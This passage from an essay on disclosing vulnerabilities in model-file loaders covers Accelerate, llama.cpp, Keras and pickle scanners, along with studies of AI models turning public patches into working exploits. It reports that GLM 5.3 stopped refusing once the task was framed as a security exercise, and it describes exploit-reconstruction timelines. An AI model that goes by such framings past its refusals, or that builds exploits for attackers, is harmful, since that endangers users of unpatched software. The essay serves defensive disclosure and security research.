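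The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a Trend Micro programme that buys vulnerability reports and passes them to vendors, had a less cooperative response from Hugging Face. Its report concerned Accelerate, a library for training models on several processors, which could run an attacker's code while reading a checkpoint. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Accelerate Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives the sequence:

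1. On 3 September 2025, ZDI submitted the report to an outside bounty programme.
2. On 11 September, the programme rejected it as out of scope. ZDI replied that it did not want a reward and asked when a fix would come.
3. On 12 September, ZDI emailed the vendor's security team directly.
4. On 14 October, the vendor confirmed that it would change nothing and closed the report as "informative".
5. On 12 December, ZDI gave notice that it would publish six days later.
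6. On 18 December, 106 days after the first report, it published the flaw without a patch.

ZDI was right to contact Hugging Face after the bounty programme rejected the report, because a vendor may want to fix a flaw even if it falls outside what a bounty programme pays for. But once Hugging Face had refused, keeping the flaw secret no longer gave anyone time to prepare a fix. Hugging Face could have reconsidered during the next 65 days, but attackers could also have found the flaw in that time.

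Whether the flaw was a vulnerability depends on what Accelerate's developers had told users about checkpoints from strangers, and ZDI's advisory doesn't cite any assurance that the flaw violated. The advisory also gave users little guidance, telling them to "restrict interaction with the product". A shorter notice in October telling users to load only checkpoints they trusted would have been more useful.

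### llama.cpp, from a six-day fix to a year of closed reports

GGUF flaws used to be fixed and disclosed quickly. Willison recounts in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* that the developers learned of a group of memory-corruption flaws on 23 January 2024 and had patches in place on 29 January. Talos, Cisco's security research group, published *llama.cpp GGUF library info->ne heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024) the following month.

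On 15 May 2026, someone using a numbered email address posted six flaws in the GGUF parsers, with proof-of-concept code attached, to oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. The post, *Security Advisory*, gives the same date for discovery and publication, and its timeline includes no contact with the project. This was full disclosure, although the llama.cpp maintainers had asked in their March 2026 policy for such flaws in either parser to be reported privately.

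The poster rated one flaw critical, two high and three medium. These ratings look too high. The critical flaw depends on an overflow on 32-bit systems, which few people now use to run language models. The two high flaws involve attempts to use far too much memory, and most of the medium ones are missing checks that might cause trouble. All of them may deserve repairs, but none was so urgent that the poster couldn't have given the maintainers a few weeks to fix it.

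None of the six flaws had a CVE identifier. Tech Times' *llama.cpp GGUF Parser Flaws* pointed out that companies relying on vulnerability scanners to decide what to patch would therefore miss them. Attackers could still find the relevant lines of code on the mailing list.

A week later, ZDI chose a slower disclosure for three llama.cpp findings of its own. vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-31124* (2026) and *ZDI-CAN-30902* (2026), and the listing for the availability flaw scored at 5.5, all give a report date of 22 May and a deadline of 19 September. The maintainers therefore had 120 days, a month more than their own policy requested, and the public listings named only the product and the severity.

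Tokarev and Itach spent much longer trying to work with the project. Their ten findings cover several parts of llama.cpp, and only some involve model files. The two most severe are in the server. Their account gives these dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 July 2025 | They report the first flaw, an overflow in the core library |
| 20 October 2025 | They ask MITRE for CVEs. MITRE issues request numbers for several reports but never assigns a CVE |
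| 5 January 2026 | The first report is closed without a fix |
| 7 January 2026 | They report flaws in the Android sample code, and the reports are closed the same day |
| About April 2026 | They report the server flaws |
| About May 2026 | The server report is closed without a fix |
| 7 May 2026 | VulnCheck reserves CVEs for all ten |
| 1 June 2026 | A new check finds five still unpatched |
| 7 August 2026 | They publish, and offer their own patches for those five |

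This is the researchers' account, and Tokarev and Itach give few of the maintainers' reasons. The Android closure is the easiest to understand because the developers had replaced the sample code three weeks before the report arrived, although the researchers say the new version only partly fixes the problem.

The server flaws are harder to dismiss because, in about one of every 100 attempts, the researchers made the server read memory at an address they had chosen. That is more serious than a crash and should have been enough to justify a fix, even though the flaws affect only servers with an optional memory-saving feature turned on and the researchers did not get as far as running code.

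The researchers were justified in publishing. By August, the first flaw had been reported 390 days earlier and closed seven months earlier, and the maintainers had known about the server flaws for about four months. If anything, the researchers waited too long to publish the oldest finding. By going to VulnCheck, they gave users identifiers to search for, and the patches gave users a way to address the five open flaws.

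| Case | Best response from the maintainers | Days from first report to publication |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, Keras | Fix after 14 days | 79 |
| ZDI, Accelerate | Refusal after 41 days | 106 |
| oss-security post, GGUF parsers | None possible before publication | 0 |
| Tokarev and Itach, llama.cpp | Some fixes, several reports closed | 390 for the oldest flaw |

### Whether llama.cpp stopped taking private reports

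llama.cpp's policy still offered private reporting in March 2026. The evidence that the maintainers later closed it is the notice quoted in *Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation*, which includes the words "Emails will be ignored".

An older copy of llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* makes a temporary closure more plausible. It has a hidden comment reading "normal version" before the instructions for private reports. The maintainers would have little need for that label unless they also had another version, perhaps for periods when they could not take reports.

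Other public reports from 2026 do not settle the matter. Corona's July public issue about the web interface followed a rule already in the March policy. Debian's *CVE-2026-18581* concerns a flaw in the code that reads chat templates. The finder told the project through a public issue and had received no response when the CVE came out. The file containing that code was also not among the parts for which the maintainers accepted private reports.

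Private reporting was open in March but may have been closed by July, possibly temporarily. GitHub shows its private reporting form only when a project has turned it on, so a finder can check before reporting.

The quoted notice gives no reason for a closure, but the March policy makes the maintainers' difficulty clear. They are volunteers who work on reports "on a reasonable-effort basis", and they were asking other contributors to help review private disclosures. Other projects were under similar pressure. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026), the open-source developer Jeremy Stanley describes "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* says the problem is much bigger for open-source projects than for companies such as Microsoft and Google, because the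 projects rely on a limited number of volunteers.

Public reports ease that load because any contributor can help check them. They are sensible for a missing feature or a harmless crash, but a public report of memory corruption in a widely copied parser gives attackers the demonstration file on the same day as the maintainers. If the project has no private reporting form, the finder should take a serious flaw to CERT/CC or another coordinator. A public patch also discloses the flaw, because the change shows what was wrong, so the finder should test the patch thoroughly and have it ready to merge before posting it.

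*Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the developers released a fix for a serious flaw on 24 November 2026, two days before VulnCheck disclosed it. The flaw was in the component that spreads a model across several machines and did not involve a model file, but the case shows that users can still get a fix before the public announcement.

### How likely someone else is to find the flaw

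Waiting protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and the Keras reports suggest that this time can be short. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) notes that JFrog and the researcher Peng Zhou each discovered and reported the same safe-mode bypass. It matches the first Keras flaw that Digregorio and colleagues reported, so at least three parties seem to have found it independently. JFrog and Digregorio's group also both found the bypass of the fix.

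These are only a few cases, and Keras was an obvious target. Its developers had introduced safe mode to fix a known vulnerability, so security researchers had good reason to examine the same few checks. The GGUF parser attracts similar attention. The person who found the oversized-tensor crash listed several recent reports by other people about nearby code, including one on the incomplete repair.

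AI has made such overlaps more common. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, now arrive more than once. The message does not give a period, but a rough calculation shows what such a figure would mean for deadlines. Suppose that a third of flaws have a second finder within 90 days, and that the chance is the same every day. The probability that someone else has found a given flaw after *t* days is then:

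P(t) = 1 − (2/3)^(t/90)

| Days of waiting | Chance of a second finder |
|---|---|
| 30 | 13% |
| 45 | 18% |
| 60 | 24% |
| 90 | 33% |
| 180 | 56% |

The real pattern is probably less even, because several people will find an easy flaw in the first week while a subtle one may stay hidden for years. The figures also count only people who report what they find. Attackers don't report, so the true chance of a second finder is higher, although not every second finder is an attacker.

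Some people conclude that secrecy is no longer worth much. Clemens Lang, in the message Bagnall replied to, argued that everyone should treat a flaw found by a language model as already public. Valsorda writes that embargoes matter much less than they used to, since attackers can ask their own models to look for flaws. But Valsorda adds that attackers probably have the same trouble as defenders in telling real findings from false ones. A confirmed report with a working file would solve that problem for them, which is a good reason not to publish one on the first day.

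AI also makes publication more dangerous. Bagnall notes that language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, and argues that fixes should therefore be coordinated. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, who thinks AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so projects need to patch and release faster. For GGUF, where one public fix can expose several other programs, these arguments support a short private period that ends for everyone at once.

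In the rough calculation, cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of a second finder from 33% to 13%. Publishing immediately raises it to 100%. A private wait is therefore still better than none when someone is working on a repair, but its value falls with each week and disappears when the maintainers refuse to act. The finder can set the date accordingly:

| Situation | Reasonable course |
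|---|---|
| The maintainers are working on a fix | Keep to the project's deadline or the usual 90 days |
| A second person reports the same flaw | Tell the maintainers that others know, and ask for an earlier date |
| The fix is out but there is no advisory | Publish within about 30 days, even if nobody replies about coordination |
| Nobody answers | Try another channel after about two weeks, without restarting the deadline |
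| The maintainers refuse to change anything | Give about a week's notice, then warn users |
| Attackers are using the flaw | Agree on a warning within days |

The first message should include the intended publication date. Maintainers can then object early, and a finder who later has to publish alone can show that the maintainers knew the date from the start.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

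Until recently, most disclosure deadlines were matters of custom. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) adds some that are law. Since 11 September 2026, its Article 14 has required manufacturers of software and connected devices on the EU market to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting:

| Deadline | What the manufacturer must send |
|---|---|
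| Within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation | An early warning |
| Within 72 hours | A notification with general information about the flaw, the exploit and any countermeasures |
| Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | A final report |

Manufacturers send these reports through a single platform to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

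A finder's report does not normally trigger this deadline. The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. A test with an inert payload on the finder's own machine does not meet that definition.

The duties also do not apply to most volunteers. The Act applies to software supplied as part of a commercial activity, so a person who contributes to a free library, or publishes one without making money from it, is not a manufacturer. The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must report exploited flaws only to the extent that it is involved in developing the software, and authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act.

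The duties do apply to companies that build products on volunteers' work. A company that sells a desktop program containing llama.cpp is responsible for the whole program, including the GGUF parser. If attackers used a malicious model file against its customers, the company would have 24 hours to send the early warning, even though the volunteers who wrote the parser might not have to report anything to the authorities. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will also have to report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written.

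Someone who finds a malicious file in circulation that exploits a loader should send its hash, its location and the evidence of an attack to the loader's maintainers and the hub, and also to the companies whose products open such files.

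## Deciding how much detail to publish

When the private stage ends, the finder has to decide how much detail to publish. The private report explains how to reproduce the flaw, so publishing it unchanged would show attackers how to do the same. But users can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about, and withholding details hides less when the fix is already public, as it often is.

### Six levels of public detail

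A publication can stop at any of the levels below. Each level normally includes everything above it in the table.

| Level of detail | User gains | Scanner author gains | Peer reviewer gains | Attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice that a flaw exists | A reason to be careful with strangers' files | Early warning | Nothing to check | A product to search |
| 2. Affected versions and fix | Everything needed to update | The software and formats to watch | Confirmation that the maintainers changed something | Two versions to compare |
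| 3. Root cause, in words | A way to tell whether their own settings expose them | Enough to write a general detection rule | An explanation to test against the source code | A description of what to build |
| 4. Partial excerpt of a malicious file | Little | A concrete pattern to look for | The key step, but not the result | A template with parts missing |
| 5. Complete working file | A way to test an installation, at some risk | A sample for testing the rule | A result to reproduce | A proven attack that needs only a new payload |
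| 6. Tool that generates such files | Nothing more | Many variants for testing | The exact difference between malicious and control files | New malicious files without understanding the flaw |

Users get most of what they need from the version numbers and the root cause. A complete malicious file would let them test their own installation, but checking the version number is quicker and safer. The people who want more than the root cause are scanner authors and reviewers, who are far fewer than users and easier to reach privately.

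For some formats, a working malicious file is almost as useful to an attacker as a tool that generates such files. An attacker with one malicious .keras file can open the archive, change the payload in its readable description and save the result as a new file. In a GGUF file that corrupts memory, changing the payload may disturb the arrangement of values that makes the attack work, so a generator would save the attacker more effort.

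### Where real publications fall

The public listings for ZDI's unpublished llama.cpp findings were bare notices. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026), a 30 July advisory about a library of image-recognition models, gives more detail. It says that a malicious checkpoint can run code because the library does not properly validate the data, and that version 1.0.26 fixes the flaw. It includes no code and does not explain which check was missing.

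The advisory links to the two code changes that made up the fix, so ZDI withheld the explanation only from people who don't read code. Users who rely on the text can't tell whether a particular setting or file format avoids the danger. Two sentences about the root cause would have helped them and told attackers very little that they couldn't learn from the code changes.

Digregorio and colleagues printed partial excerpts for four of their six Keras and Skops flaws. Exploiting the other two required only an older or differently packaged file that the library would load without its usual protections. The paper also links to a public repository with the complete proofs of concept, so printing only excerpts made the paper easier to read without withholding anything from attackers. For their scanner tests, the researchers released either the model files or the scripts that generate them.

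The researchers protected users by withholding details that could enable an exploit until a date they had coordinated with the maintainers and security teams. They used a command shell as the payload. An inert payload would have been more cautious because an attacker would have had more to change.

HiddenLayer's October 2025 advisory on Keras gives the highest level of detail. It quotes the faulty code, explains the cause and prints a complete script that builds a malicious .keras file. The payload only displays a message, but a reader could replace it by editing one line.

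HiddenLayer published the script 65 days after the fix, and the flaw affected only Keras 3.11.0 to 3.11.2. The same script for a flaw in every version of Keras would have put many more people at risk. But the script added little for defenders, because the explanation and quoted code already showed what a scanner should look for.

### The case for publishing everything

People who favour publishing a working exploit after a fix usually rely on three premises:

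1. Other people must be able to verify the claim.
2. Defenders need the details to build detection.
3. The patch reveals the flaw anyway, so holding back the rest protects nobody.

The argument that others need full details to check a claim is strongest for research papers. If researchers report that a scanner missed a malicious file, others need that file or a very similar one to check the claim. Later researchers may also want the file to test whether a new version of the scanner does better. But a reviewer can receive the file privately, and maintainers have already verified an ordinary loader bug by the time they publish a fix.

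Verification matters more when the maintainers reject a report, since readers then have only the finder's word. But a public exploit is also most dangerous then, because there is no fix to install. A coordinator or another research team could run the exploit file and publicly confirm the result without releasing the file.

Some direct evidence supports the second premise. After the first of the Milan team's Keras flaws became public, Hugging Face announced new detection rules from Protect AI and cited that flaw's CVE as an example of what the rules could detect. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their demonstration file, Protect AI's scanner flagged it.

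The rule that caught the file covers any Keras model that includes a layer from outside Keras. It describes the root cause, and a scanner author could probably have written it from a short explanation. The author would still want a working file to test the rule and some harmless models to check for false alarms. A finder can send these privately to the few companies whose scanners Hugging Face uses.

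Private sharing leaves out defenders who don't know the file exists, such as a bank's security team or the author of a small open-source scanner. Stating in the advisory that a test file is available, and giving an address for requests, can solve much of this. Publishing the file would reach all of them, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone used it. Several weeks after the Skops flaws became public, for example, none of Hugging Face's scanners covered the format.

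The third premise holds for the root cause of a vulnerability in open-source software, because anyone can compare the code before and after the fix. It holds less well for a working exploit file, because an attacker who has found the changed lines still has to build a model file that reaches them, get it past the other checks and confirm that it works.

The attacker also has to notice the fix among the project's ordinary changes. Keras's developers closed a pickle loophole in January 2025 without an advisory, and a person watching the project could easily have missed it. An advisory that links to the fix removes this step. These obstacles are worth preserving only if they take attackers a meaningful amount of time, and how long they take now depends heavily on AI.

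### The case against exploit code

ThreatDown, which sells security software to businesses, takes the opposite position in its disclosure policy, last edited in January 2026. The company calls three practices "non-responsible disclosure": publishing proof-of-concept exploit code, giving more detail than needed to make the point, and releasing details before a fix is available. It says these practices do more harm than good by drawing unnecessary attention to a security problem, and it pays bounties only to people who avoid them.

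A finder who submits a report also agrees never to give working exploit code to anyone else, unless the company itself publishes the code or the law requires it. The finder may still discuss the vulnerability and show what the exploit does. On the scale above, the finder may publish the root cause and perhaps a fragment that doesn't run, but not working files or generators.

The policy makes sense because an explanation is enough for most readers, and a finished exploit mainly helps people who could not have written one themselves. A company that maintains its own product can also verify and fix the flaw without outside help.

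The ban would be a poor rule for model files if applied literally. It has no end date, so it would continue long after a fix. It also covers private sharing, so a finder could not send a sample to the companies that scan model hubs. Attention is sometimes necessary, since users of a Python library often have to hear about a flaw before they will update.

### When publication helps defenders more

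Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to decide between these positions. They compare how much a publication helps attackers cause harm with how much it helps defenders prevent it. In their framework, the help to attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. The help to defenders depends on whether publication leads to a good solution and whether that solution reaches the people who need it.

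They conclude that publishing software vulnerabilities often helps defence, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. Developers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding a software flaw themselves, so secrecy protects less than it would for a difficult scientific discovery.

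Model-file flaws meet only some of these conditions.

| Shevlane and Dafoe's question | Answer for a model-file flaw |
|---|---|
| Would attackers learn of it anyway? | Often. At least three parties independently found one Keras bypass |
| Does the publication contain all they need? | A working file nearly does, because anyone can upload a changed copy to a model hub |
| Is there an effective solution? | Yes for most loader bugs, but not for a weakness built into the format |
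| Does the solution reach users? | Slowly through library updates, but quickly if a hub blocks the files |

The last point is the weak one, because Shevlane and Dafoe assume that downloaded software often updates itself, and Python libraries generally don't. A hub, however, can protect everyone who downloads from it by changing one scanner. This is a good reason to give scanner companies more detail than the public, and to give it to them before the advisory appears.

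Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse for publishing that somebody else soon will. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. For example, JFrog and the Milan team both found the bypass of Keras's first fix. If each team had released a generator early because the other might, attackers would have received one that neither team thought wise to publish.

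According to this framework, publication most helps attackers who can use a finding but could not have made it themselves. AI changes who is in this group. Someone who could not have turned a written explanation into an exploit can now ask a model to try, so less detailed disclosures have become more useful to attackers. A finished exploit file now adds less to what they can get from the explanation.

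### Slow upgrades

Digregorio and colleagues looked at how quickly people moved to Keras 3.9.0, which came out on 5 March 2025 and fixed the first flaw they had found. They counted downloads from Python's public package index until 26 March, the day before the next release.

Version 3.9.0 was the most downloaded in that period, followed by two versions from 2023, 2.15.0 (about 1.1 million downloads) and 2.13.1 (about 900,000). No other release in the 3.x series passed 500,000. Three weeks is too short to judge how many people eventually upgraded, but the 2023 versions were already more than a year old, so many systems were evidently installing them on purpose or because other software required them.

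If finders had to wait until nearly everyone had upgraded before publishing, they might wait for years. The researchers present the download counts as a hint of slow adoption, not as rigorous proof. Downloads are also a weak measure of exposure, so we can't conclude from these counts that about two million people were exposed.

Automated systems can inflate the count, as they can with the Transformers downloads. A test server that installed Keras 50 times a day would add 1,100 downloads over those 22 days. A thousand such servers could account for all the counted downloads of version 2.15.0, though few of them would load a stranger's model.

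The count can also be too low. A company may download Keras once and copy it to thousands of computers. A machine that has run the same installation since 2023 doesn't appear in the March 2025 figures, although it may be the least likely to receive an update.

An old version is not necessarily vulnerable to a new flaw. The flaw in HiddenLayer's advisory began with Keras 3.11.0, so someone running 2.15.0 was not exposed to it. Download counts don't measure how many installations have the affected version or how many of those load files from strangers. Researchers would need both numbers to estimate exposure properly.

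The figures show that some details are still unsafe to publish on the day a fix appears. They support publishing the version numbers and a clear warning immediately, because people who are slow to upgrade benefit most from a reason to hurry. Publishing a working exploit file as well would not help them further.

### How quickly AI systems rebuild exploits

Older experience suggests that receiving a finished exploit saves an attacker a lot of work. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 publicly known flaws. Researchers have since measured how AI systems do the same work.

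| Test | Starting material | Result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-GENIE, 2025 | Published CVEs and the vulnerable software | Reproduced 51% of 841 flaws | $2.77 per CVE |
| NICE, 2026 | A CVE number, with access to public information and exploits | An evaluator accepted 60 of 110 reproductions | $0.73 per CVE |
| Anthropic on Firefox, June 2026 | Code changes, without the advisory | 14 crashes and 8 working exploits from 18 fixes | First exploit in just under an hour |
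| Anthropic on Windows, June 2026 | Old and new program files, plus a short advisory | 18 crashes and 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes | About $2,000 per complete attack |
| Epoch AI on Firefox, October 2026 | Information public when each version came out | Compromised all six versions tested | About $1,000 per version |

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) introduced CVE-GENIE, a group of AI agents that rebuild a vulnerable program and try to exploit it. According to the summary in *FORGE* (2026), a later paper on a similar system, at least 308 of CVE-GENIE's failures involved setting up the software or running out of time or money. A patient attacker would therefore probably succeed more often.

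The lowest cost, $0.73 in *NICE* (2026), needs more caution. *NICE* proposes a standard way to record how to reproduce a flaw. Its agent could study exploits that other people had already published, so the $0.73 is partly the cost of adapting existing work. It is also an average that includes failed attempts, and dividing the total by the 60 accepted results gives about $1.34 each. The researchers used an inexpensive model and stopped each attempt after 90 minutes or $2.

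Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic ran a better test of what a patch reveals. They gave AI models the changes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, but not the advisory text or the original report. They also removed the developers' tests, which in real open-source projects can show an attacker how to trigger the bug. Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, still wrote eight working exploits in about 12 hours. To count as working, an exploit had to read a secret that the engine should have protected, and fail on the repaired version.

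The model could have produced its first exploit within an hour of the fix entering Firefox's public source code, 18 days before the repaired Firefox 148 came out. Users would have had little chance to protect themselves in those 18 days. For open-source software, the dangerous period can therefore begin before there is an update to install.

Anthropic was testing its own models and had an interest in showing they were capable. Epoch AI, a research group, got a similar result with a model anyone can download. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM 5.3 to attack the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The model did not refuse after they described the task as a security exercise.

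Even well-funded researchers cannot always use AI to turn a public fix into a cheap exploit. The $1,000 per version excludes experiments and preparation, which brought total spending on Firefox above $100,000. GLM 5.3 also needed more than the public fixes, because its attacks on the latest versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about another $100,000 in spending.

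Some attackers already automate this work. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google found an exposed server running a tool that examined software updates, identified the flaws they fixed and built attacks against computers that had not installed the updates. The server also held data stolen from victims. Google did not say how many organisations the tool had successfully attacked.

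### What these tests imply for model files

Browsers and operating systems are harder targets than most model loaders. An attacker who corrupts memory in Firefox still has to get past further protections. With the Keras and Skops flaws, a file only had to make the loader call a function it should have rejected. An AI system that can use a patch to work out a browser exploit should have little trouble doing the same for most flaws like these.

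Earlier results, in which agents did less well, also support this. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested agents on 80 real flaws. The agents handled simple flaws in libraries well, but they consistently failed when the target had several connected components or required a login, and they did poorly with incomplete information. A Keras loader bug is much closer to the easy cases because the attacker can test it with one library and one file.

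Memory corruption in a GGUF parser is likely to be harder to exploit. In the Firefox test, Claude Mythos Preview got a crash from 14 fixes but a working exploit from only eight. If a finder has worked out how to get from a crash to running code, an attacker may still need considerable time to do the same, even after the patch has revealed the bug.

Withholding details also delays attackers who have weaker tools. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) notes that the strongest models are expensive to use for exploits and often refuse such requests. This protection is weakening, though. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that the best downloadable model is 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models.

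Anyone disclosing a vulnerability should reveal less before there is a fix than they used to. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the problem, before the public patch was available. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a notice can give too much away. Announcing "a flaw in how llama.cpp reads tensor sizes" rather than just "a flaw in llama.cpp" leaves an attacker very little of a large program to search.

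Silvanovich's assumption that attackers can exploit a patch almost immediately seems right for open-source loader bugs, so withholding the explanation of the root cause after a fix mostly keeps it from defenders. Delaying the working exploit file makes more sense, because it gives users time to update before less capable attackers get a finished attack.

Defenders also have a weaker case for a public exploit if AI can rebuild the file cheaply, because a scanner company can use AI to do this just as an attacker can. Publishing the file might save either side a few hours and a few dollars. But a public copy also reaches attackers who would not have bothered to build one, which a finder can avoid by emailing the file to defenders who ask for it.

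### A rule for choosing a level

The finder should publish nothing until users can install a fix, as long as the maintainers are working on one. A change in the project's source code doesn't count as a fix until users can install it. If the maintainers refuse to act or attackers are already using the flaw, the finder should instead tell users which versions are affected and how to avoid the danger, explaining only as much of the cause as that advice requires.

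Once a fix is available, the finder should consider how easily someone could use it to reconstruct the attack. If the flaw is in open-source code and exploiting it takes no difficult technique, the finder can publish the root cause the same day as the fix. If the hard part of the attack is turning memory corruption into code execution, the advisory can describe the bug but should leave out the technique for doing that.

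The finder then decides who needs the working file as well as an explanation. The finder can send it privately to scanner companies and reviewers. Publishing the file is justified when many defenders need it and the finder can't identify them in advance. The public file should have an inert payload and appear at least 30 days after the fix. No study has shown that 30 days is the right delay, but it gives users time to act on the advisory without making defenders wait until every old installation is gone.

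| Situation | What to publish | What to keep private |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainers are preparing a fix | Nothing | Everything, including the name of the faulty component |
| The maintainers refuse to fix the flaw | Affected versions and how to avoid the danger | Excerpts and working files |
| Attackers are using the flaw and there is no fix | Affected versions, a workaround and hashes of known malicious files | Anything that would help others copy the attack |
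| A fix is out and the attack is easy to rebuild | Affected versions, the fix and the root cause | The working file for at least 30 days |
| A fix is out and the attack is hard to rebuild | Affected versions, the fix and a description of the bug | The technique for running code, with no set end date |

A generator is rarely worth publishing in any of these cases. Defenders would use it mainly to produce variants for testing scanners, and the people who run those tests can get it from the finder.

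Suppose the developers of Weightbox, the invented library, fix their flaw in version 4.2.2. On the day of the release, the finder could publish this advisory:

> A malicious model file can run code when Weightbox 4.1.0 to 4.2.1 loads it with default settings. Update to version 4.2.2, and until then load only files you created yourself. The loader checked function names in a file's main description but not in descriptions nested inside it. Scanner developers can write to this address for a test file.

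Anyone who compared versions 4.2.1 and 4.2.2 would see the new check, so the sentence about the cause reveals little. The finder sends the 48-kilobyte test file to the scanner companies before the release and keeps it off the public page. If requests over a month show that many other defenders need the file, the finder can publish the version of it that only writes a line of text.

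## Reporting faults that a software patch cannot remove

The Weightbox advisory could recommend updating to version 4.2.2, but for some findings about model files, the finder has no such update to recommend. If a scanner marks a malicious file as safe, its developers can correct the result for that file, but the scanner may still miss many others like it. If a model's weights contain a backdoor, updating the loader won't remove it.

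### Why a list of forbidden functions is never complete

Many scanners check the function names in a pickle file against a blocklist of functions that the scanner's makers consider dangerous. But a pickle file can name any function installed on the victim's computer, so an attacker needs only one dangerous function that the blocklist omits. To complete the list, the makers would have to assess every function in Python and in every library a user might have, and start again whenever a library changed.

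Kellas and colleagues write that such a list "cannot be complete". They evaluated PickleBall and three existing tools on the same models.

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Compares functions in the file with a blocklist | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for a few suspicious actions | 40 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
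| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allows only the functions on its list | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 |

Five of the nine models that ModelScan missed used functions that were not on its blocklist. PyTorch's loader instead uses an allowlist, which stopped every malicious model but also more than a third of the harmless ones. The 95 harmless models it stopped all came from four libraries, so a different choice of libraries would have given a very different figure.

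When a finder reports a file that a scanner missed, the scanner's makers usually blocklist the function that the file used. The scanner then catches that file but still passes a file that uses another unlisted function. This has happened with picklescan, one of the scanners that Hugging Face runs. Snyk's *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs Affecting picklescan package* (2025) records a gap in the blocklist that the developers closed in version 0.0.25. Fifteen months later, GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed a CVE for a function that every version before 0.0.33 did not flag.

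An allowlist would flag every unlisted function, so it would also produce warnings on many harmless models. A finder can suggest the change, but the scanner's makers have to judge how many false alarms their users will tolerate.

### When a miss deserves a CVE

CNAs have not treated these misses consistently. Snyk's 2025 entry lists no CVE. On 4 July 2026, the security company VulnCheck published separate CVEs for at least two picklescan misses, each covering a single function. For one of them, GCVE links to an advisory by picklescan's developers. This helps explain VulnCheck's decision, because CNAs are supposed to agree when a supplier says its product has a vulnerability.

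Otherwise, the rules discourage such CVEs. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) advised CNAs not to count a bypass of a detection tool as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. A new version, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August and replaced that example with two others. A bypass of "inherently imperfect detection" may now count if the technique is fundamentally ineffective or if the product's implementation of it has a specific vulnerability. The new rules are not retroactive, so they do not affect VulnCheck's July records.

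Under the new wording, one function missing from a blocklist looks like ordinary imperfection and would probably not qualify for a CVE. A scanner that shows "Safe" for a file it never analysed is more likely to qualify, because its developers made a specific mistake and can correct it. The argument that any blocklist is fundamentally ineffective against a format as flexible as pickle seems too strong, since ModelScan caught 75 of 84 malicious models. Under the rules, a CNA that still cannot decide after a good-faith effort should assign the CVE.

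In a related case in March 2026, CERT/CC withdrew a CVE after the researcher had published a proof of concept. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0866 REJECTED* (2026) reproduces CERT/CC's reason, which was that the technique was "an obfuscation method" and did not bypass any security control. The withdrawal notice names no product, so it shows how CERT/CC reasons but sets no precedent for model files.

Accepting a scanner's misses as vulnerabilities also raises the question of how many CVEs to assign. The rules recommend a separate CVE for each flaw that developers can fix independently, and adding a function to a blocklist fixes only that miss. A CNA could therefore assign a CVE for every function the list ever lacked. A single CVE for the blocklist design would describe the weakness better, but it would stay open for as long as the scanner used a blocklist.

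A better test for whether to publish a CVE is whether anyone besides the scanner's makers has to act, which the CVE rules also give as a reason to publish. People install picklescan on their own systems, so they can learn from a CVE that they need to update it. Protect AI's scanner runs on Hugging Face's site, so most users would have nothing to do if a CVE were published for a threat it missed there. They would learn more from a corrected label on the file.

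### Testing Hugging Face's scanners with eleven files

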